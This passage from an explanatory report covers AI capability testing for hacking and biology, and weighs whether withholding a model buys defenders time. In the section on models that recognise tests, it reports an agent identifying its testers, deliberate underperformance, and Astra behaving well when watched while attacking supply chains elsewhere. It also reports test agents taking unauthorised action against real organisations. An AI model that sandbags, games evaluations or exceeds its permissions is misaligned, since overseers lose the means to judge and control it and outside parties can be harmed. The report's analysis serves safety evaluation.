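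The trial took place in the summer of 2025 and used models available then. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Models have improved rapidly on The Last Ones since the trial. They may not have improved as much at helping in a laboratory, but this progress is a good reason not to treat a 2025 result as current.

Developers have mostly run cheaper studies of written work. In *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI asked 50 biology experts and 50 students questions about the stages of making a biological threat, and gave some of them access to GPT-4. Access raised the experts' accuracy by an average of 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic found a much larger effect in a trial described in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.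 People who planned how to acquire a biological weapon scored an average of 25% with the internet alone and 63% with Opus 4.

Opus 4 came out in May 2025, so it belongs to about the same generation as the models in the laboratory trial. The results can both be right, because a model may help someone write a much better plan, and the same person may still contaminate the samples or fail to notice that a culture has died. The laboratory trial is better evidence of whether novices could do the practical work than any score for a written plan, but it provides very little evidence of how much time a model would save someone who already has the practical skills.

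Later expert assessments concern that more skilled group. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That judgment does not contradict a trial that tested novices with older models. No independent trial has yet measured how much faster a trained team works with a model like Mythos 5.

### Models that recognise a test

All these inferences assume that the model is trying to succeed, but a model that can tell it is being tested might not try. Practice networks often look artificial because they have no ordinary users, little normal traffic and an unusually convenient series of flaws. Descriptions of well-known tests may also be in the model's training data. In April 2026 AISI described putting an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the organisation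 by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research.

Recognising a test does not help a model complete an attack beyond its ability, so a genuine success still counts. It mainly makes failures, the results people use to argue for release, weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose testers think a model is equally likely to have the ability or lack it, and that a model with the ability would fail the test 10% of the time. A failure then lowers the probability that the model has the ability from 50% to about 9%. If there is also a 40% chance that a model with the ability would recognise the test and deliberately do badly, the same failure lowers the probability only to about 32%.

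This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. During training, developers reward models for refusing or avoiding dangerous work, and a model may have learned to refuse or avoid it most reliably in situations that look like tests.

Tests of conduct are especially unreliable because a model can pass by behaving well while it is being watched. When OpenAI left security systems exposed as bait in its tests, Astra never attacked them. In September, AISI reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The tests were different, so the results do not prove that Astra recognised either one as a test, but they show that it is unsafe to assume good behaviour in one artificial setting will continue in another.

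Testers can look for deliberate underperformance by training a model further on the task and rewarding success. A model that had been holding back may improve much faster than one that had to learn the skill. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss was useful partly for this reason. In late 2025 AISI compared ten methods of detecting underperformance, which indicates that none was yet accepted as standard.

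Evaluators can also make tests harder to distinguish from real work, but realistic tests can be dangerous. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later examined why one of the models involved, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, and tightened the security of its tests. A fully isolated network is safer for people outside the test, but it may make it easier for a capable model to recognise that it is being tested.

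### Using a test result in a release decision

Tests work best when they compare models under the same conditions. With the same budget on the same network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and the leading American models averaged 28.5, which is good evidence that Kimi K3 is weaker at this kind of attack. It is much harder to tell from an average of 17 steps how many companies criminals will break into.

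A verified success is enough to justify precautions that a developer can reverse, such as limiting access while it runs harder tests. To justify withholding a model permanently, the developer would also need evidence about defended systems or the people who would use the model. Waiting for proof of real harm would be unreasonable, because people would have to be harmed first.

When a model fails a test of dangerous capabilities, the result should be treated as valid only for a limited time, because it applies to one version of the model with a particular budget and set of tools. When AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview within weeks, the score doubled. A developer that hosts its model can repeat the test as tools improve, but a publisher of open weights has to test before release, with larger budgets and better tools than attackers have today.

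Even a well-run test may leave the decision open. The results for Kimi K3 came out four days before Moonshot AI's planned deadline for publishing the weights. Under the lowest rule proposed by Anterola and colleagues, the model would have needed stronger safeguards because it had completed the attack. Somebody measuring marginal risk against the best closed models could have approved the release, because Kimi K3 was far behind them, but it was a clear advance on the open models that people could already download. More runs would have made the estimated success rate more precise, but Moonshot AI would still have had to decide which comparison to use.

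## Whether holding a model back buys enough time

Anthropic could withhold Claude Mythos Preview but could not stop Moonshot AI or anyone else from publishing a similar model. Withholding a model is therefore worthwhile only if other developers take long enough to catch up and defenders use the delay to fix what attackers would have exploited. Software is the best field for checking this, because researchers have measured how far open models trail closed ones at hacking, and Anthropic publishes counts of the flaws maintainers have fixed.

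### How far open models trail closed ones

The delay gained by holding a model back depends mainly on how soon open models catch up, because nobody can monitor or switch off a copy on an attacker's own computer. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score for each model. In May 2026 it estimated that since January the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Scores for individual models are uncertain. For example, Epoch gave Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6, with a range from about 148 to 159.

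A general score is only a rough guide to hacking ability, so in July AISI compared models directly on 70 short hacking tasks and on its simulated networks. On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. On the networks, it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The true lag may be slightly shorter, because AISI had done little to get the best performance out of the open models.

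A newer estimate, listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page in October, puts open models six to seven months behind on hacking, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so this does not necessarily mean open models had fallen further behind. Epoch's estimates of the general lag have also varied. They were five to 22 months in 2024, as Özcan and colleagues report, and about three months in October 2025.

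These figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level open models have now, not how long open models will take to match today's best closed model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June, when GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index. GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. If closed developers gained those nine points suddenly, open developers might need much longer than 3.4 months to do the same. AISI similarly warned that its estimate rested on closed models released before the large jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

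Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would put an open model at its level between August and November. It is not clear whether one had caught up by then. In July Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated company attack once in ten attempts, but its average progress was close to that of Opus 4.6, a model five months older. It also trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at writing exploits, according to The Decoder. Epoch's October estimate would put GLM-5.3 at roughly the level closed models had reached by March or April, which is too imprecise to show whether it had matched Mythos Preview. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing dangerous abilities, gave a vague forecast in April, saying that people should prepare for such abilities to be widely available in "6, 12, 24 months", as quoted in The News International's *Project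 Glasswing explained*.

OpenAI's closed model, GPT-5.5, caught up much faster. OpenAI released it 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and it completed AISI's simulated attack about as often as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. OpenAI could still filter requests and close accounts, so attackers did not get unrestricted use of the ability, but the delay then depended on both companies' safeguards.

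### Claims that smaller models found the same flaws

If cheap public models could already do what Mythos Preview did, withholding it gained no time. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models, according to *Mythos Sets the World on Edge*, a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security. The strength of the claim depends on what information Aisle gave the models in advance, which the post does not describe.

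Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, or small units of code, and ten of them contain a flaw. A researcher who has read Anthropic's announcement can show a model one of those ten and ask what is wrong with it. A correct answer shows that the model can recognise the flaw when told where to look. To replace Mythos Preview, the model would have to search all 10,000 functions. If it recognised all ten flaws but also wrongly flagged a tenth of the sound functions, somebody would have to check 1,009 reports.

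False alarms are a realistic worry. Schneier on Security describes research on similar models in which an AI that caught nearly every real flaw also reported plausible but nonexistent ones in code that programmers had already repaired. A fair test would give the small model whole programs, some of them already repaired, without hints, and ask for working exploits. A small model that only recognises a flaw has not matched Mythos Preview, which turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks. Anthropic's previous best model managed two.

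Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has better evidence that Mythos Preview was not unique. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how Mozilla's engineers built software that let Opus 4.6, an older model, write and run its own tests. Opus 4.6 found many previously unknown flaws, so nobody could have given it the answers. It is neither small nor open, but the public could use it two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

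According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Some of the increase may have come from Mozilla's improved tools. Even so, the result makes it hard to accept the claim in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Mythos is no better than other models at finding flaws.

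### How many flaws maintainers repaired

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. A post on Openwall (2026), a site for security mailing lists, recorded the counts of reports and repairs in May.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
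| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 12% |

By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94%. The confirmed flaws include some that somebody had already reported and some that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had reached maintainers. Anthropic says it and its partners lack the capacity to report all the rest.

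Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports directly to maintainers without an independent check. Some maintainers had asked for this, but they then have to do the checking themselves. The maintainers of curl, for example, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed the other nine, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

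In May Anthropic said that serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average. That average left out the slow cases because it could only include repaired flaws, and maintainers had by then repaired 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly to give them more time to write repairs.

Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who wrote the November analysis, considers the project a failure. He counts only 217 repairs because he uses Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws rather than the dashboard's total of 629. The ledger identifies a flaw only after its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the difference. Garrity also found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the main public catalogue, so 217 is probably too low. But even if 629 is right, maintainers had repaired only about one in eight of the flaws reported to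 them.

Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) found 18 flaws that somebody had repaired before Anthropic reported them. If maintainers can find the same flaws independently, attackers may be able to as well, and a flaw becomes more dangerous the longer it waits in Anthropic's queue. Garrity later attributes a rise in duplicates in the ledger to other people finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these duplicates as repeats of Anthropic's own findings, so they do not support his point.

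The backlog is less alarming than its size suggests, because many of the flaws are minor. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. He takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number would also be low if restricting the model and repairing the flaws had worked.

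Companies repaired their own code much faster than open-source projects did. Anthropic reported in May that customers had used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It attributed the difference mainly to staffing, since a company can assign employees to its own code while open-source projects usually rely on volunteers. The repairs also show that defenders can do a great deal without access to the most restricted model.

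### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers on November 5. According to CNA, OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity. They also used it to develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown.

Mozilla had begun releasing repairs for Firefox. OpenAI had reported 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers and proposed repairs. CNA does not say how many of those repairs the maintainers had accepted, or how the 304 findings overlap with the 588 unknown flaws. If the proposed repairs are usually right, they could save maintainers a lot of time, because checking a repair is often quicker than writing one.

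The Firefox result suggests that one head start may not be enough, because a newer model can expose defenders to flaws the earlier one missed. Mozilla had already fixed 271 flaws with the help of Mythos Preview, and about six months later a newer model found another 81 serious ones. Some may have been in new code, but others had probably been there all along.

### Comparing the lag with the time to repair

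A lag of four to seven months is about 17 to 30 weeks. The table compares this with the time needed to protect three kinds of system from a newly found flaw. The two-week figure for writing a repair is Anthropic's average, and the other figures are illustrative assumptions.

| | Web browser | Volunteer-run library | Hospital device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking and reporting the flaw | 1 week | 12 weeks | 12 weeks |
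| Writing the repair | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Installing it on most machines | 2 weeks | 8 weeks | 104 weeks |
| Total | 5 weeks | 22 weeks | 118 weeks |

Most of the browser's users are safe long before an open model catches up. Users of the library, a piece of shared code that other programs rely on, are safe if an open model takes seven months to catch up, but exposed for five weeks if it takes four months. The hospital device stays exposed for well over a year either way. For the library, checking and reporting the flaw takes six times as long as repairing it, so hiring more reviewers would help more than writing repairs faster.

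The actual totals are less encouraging than the middle column. Between May 22 and November 2, maintainers repaired 532 of the flaws Anthropic had reported, or about 100 a month. At that rate, they would repair 400 to 700 flaws in four to seven months. But in November they still had 4,458 reported flaws left, which would take nearly four years. Many of those reports will prove false or trivial, and maintainers presumably start with the most serious flaws. Still, the number of reports had grown by about 3,500 since May 22, so maintainers were falling further behind.

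Publishing a repair can also help attackers. Open-source developers often put a repair in their public code before users receive the update, and anyone can study the change to find the flaw. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. An open model does not have to match Mythos Preview to do this, because the repair shows where the flaw is. Even browser makers therefore need to shorten the time between publishing a repair and delivering it to users.

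Anthropic normally publishes the details of a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. From January 2027 it plans to use a 30-day period for serious flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter period pressures maintainers to act before open models catch up. But if maintainers cannot work that quickly, Anthropic would be revealing unfixed flaws to attackers.

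### Equipment that is seldom updated, and biology

Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software used in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank. The maintainers repaired it, but the repair reaches a device only when the manufacturer includes it in an update and the owner installs that update. Anthropic counts a flaw as repaired once the maintainers release a repair, so its count doesn't show how many devices have received the repair.

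Factory control systems, medical devices and old banking software are even harder to protect. Schneier argues that Mythos Preview probably performs worst on these systems because they are least like the popular software in its training data. The model's users may therefore find few of the flaws in them. An attacker who knows the equipment well could supply the expertise the model lacks and find more.

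Owners of such equipment can still use a delay to disconnect machines that do not need the internet, require a second proof of identity at login, and start keeping records that would reveal an intrusion. Anthropic recommends measures like the last two because they do not depend on any single repair arriving in time. A hospital that would need ten years to replace its devices could do much of this in six months.

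In biology, a delay of a few months mostly postpones the danger. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models already outperform experts with PhDs at writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting experiments. AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag applies only to hacking, and AISI warns against extending it to other abilities. Even if the lag in biology were the same, seven months would be too short for most of the defences discussed earlier, such as new vaccines.

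### Whether restricted access has held

A restriction ends early if somebody steals the model or copies its abilities. One way to copy them is distillation, training one model on another's answers, which doesn't require access to the weights. According to CNA, OpenAI said in November that it was seeing more attempts to misuse its models, including by groups trying to distill them. It is not publicly known how many of these attempts succeeded.

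The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models at writing exploits. A model trained on a public system's answers would learn little from requests the system refused. If that happened with Kimi K3, safeguards on public models slowed the spread of hacking ability even while other abilities spread. But nobody has shown that it happened, and Moonshot's own training choices could also explain the gap.

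Outsiders cannot confirm that access restrictions have worked, because they learn only about the failures that companies detect and disclose. Safeguards on the public versions have sometimes failed, as when Amazon's researchers got around those on Claude Fable 5. Copying also gives reason to expect a shorter lag once a developer makes a model widely available, because more users means more answers to learn from.

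### Who gains from a short delay

A short delay in releasing a model prevents some harm even if nobody uses the time to prepare. Suppose public access to the model would cause $500 million of extra damage a month and bring $600 million of benefits. Withholding it for five months prevents $2.5 billion of damage but loses $3 billion of benefits, for a net loss of $500 million. If defenders also use those months to make repairs that prevent $1 billion of later damage, the delay has a net benefit of $500 million. When the costs and benefits are this close, the case for withholding the model depends on what defenders repair.

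The best evidence for delaying a release comes from widely used software. Mozilla's 271 repairs, for example, protect everyone who updates Firefox. Schneier's complaint that Anthropic alone chose which systems to protect first is stronger for specialised equipment. He would give more access to academics and to specialists in fields such as medical devices and control systems. Anthropic has since given access to suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which partly addresses his complaint. But these suppliers still have to get repairs onto equipment that their customers seldom update.

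Open models can help defenders who are not on a developer's list for access to a restricted model. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes such systems could stop millions of other attacks. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face has engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack. A hospital without such engineers would gain little from an open model or a longer delay unless somebody paid for staff to secure its equipment.
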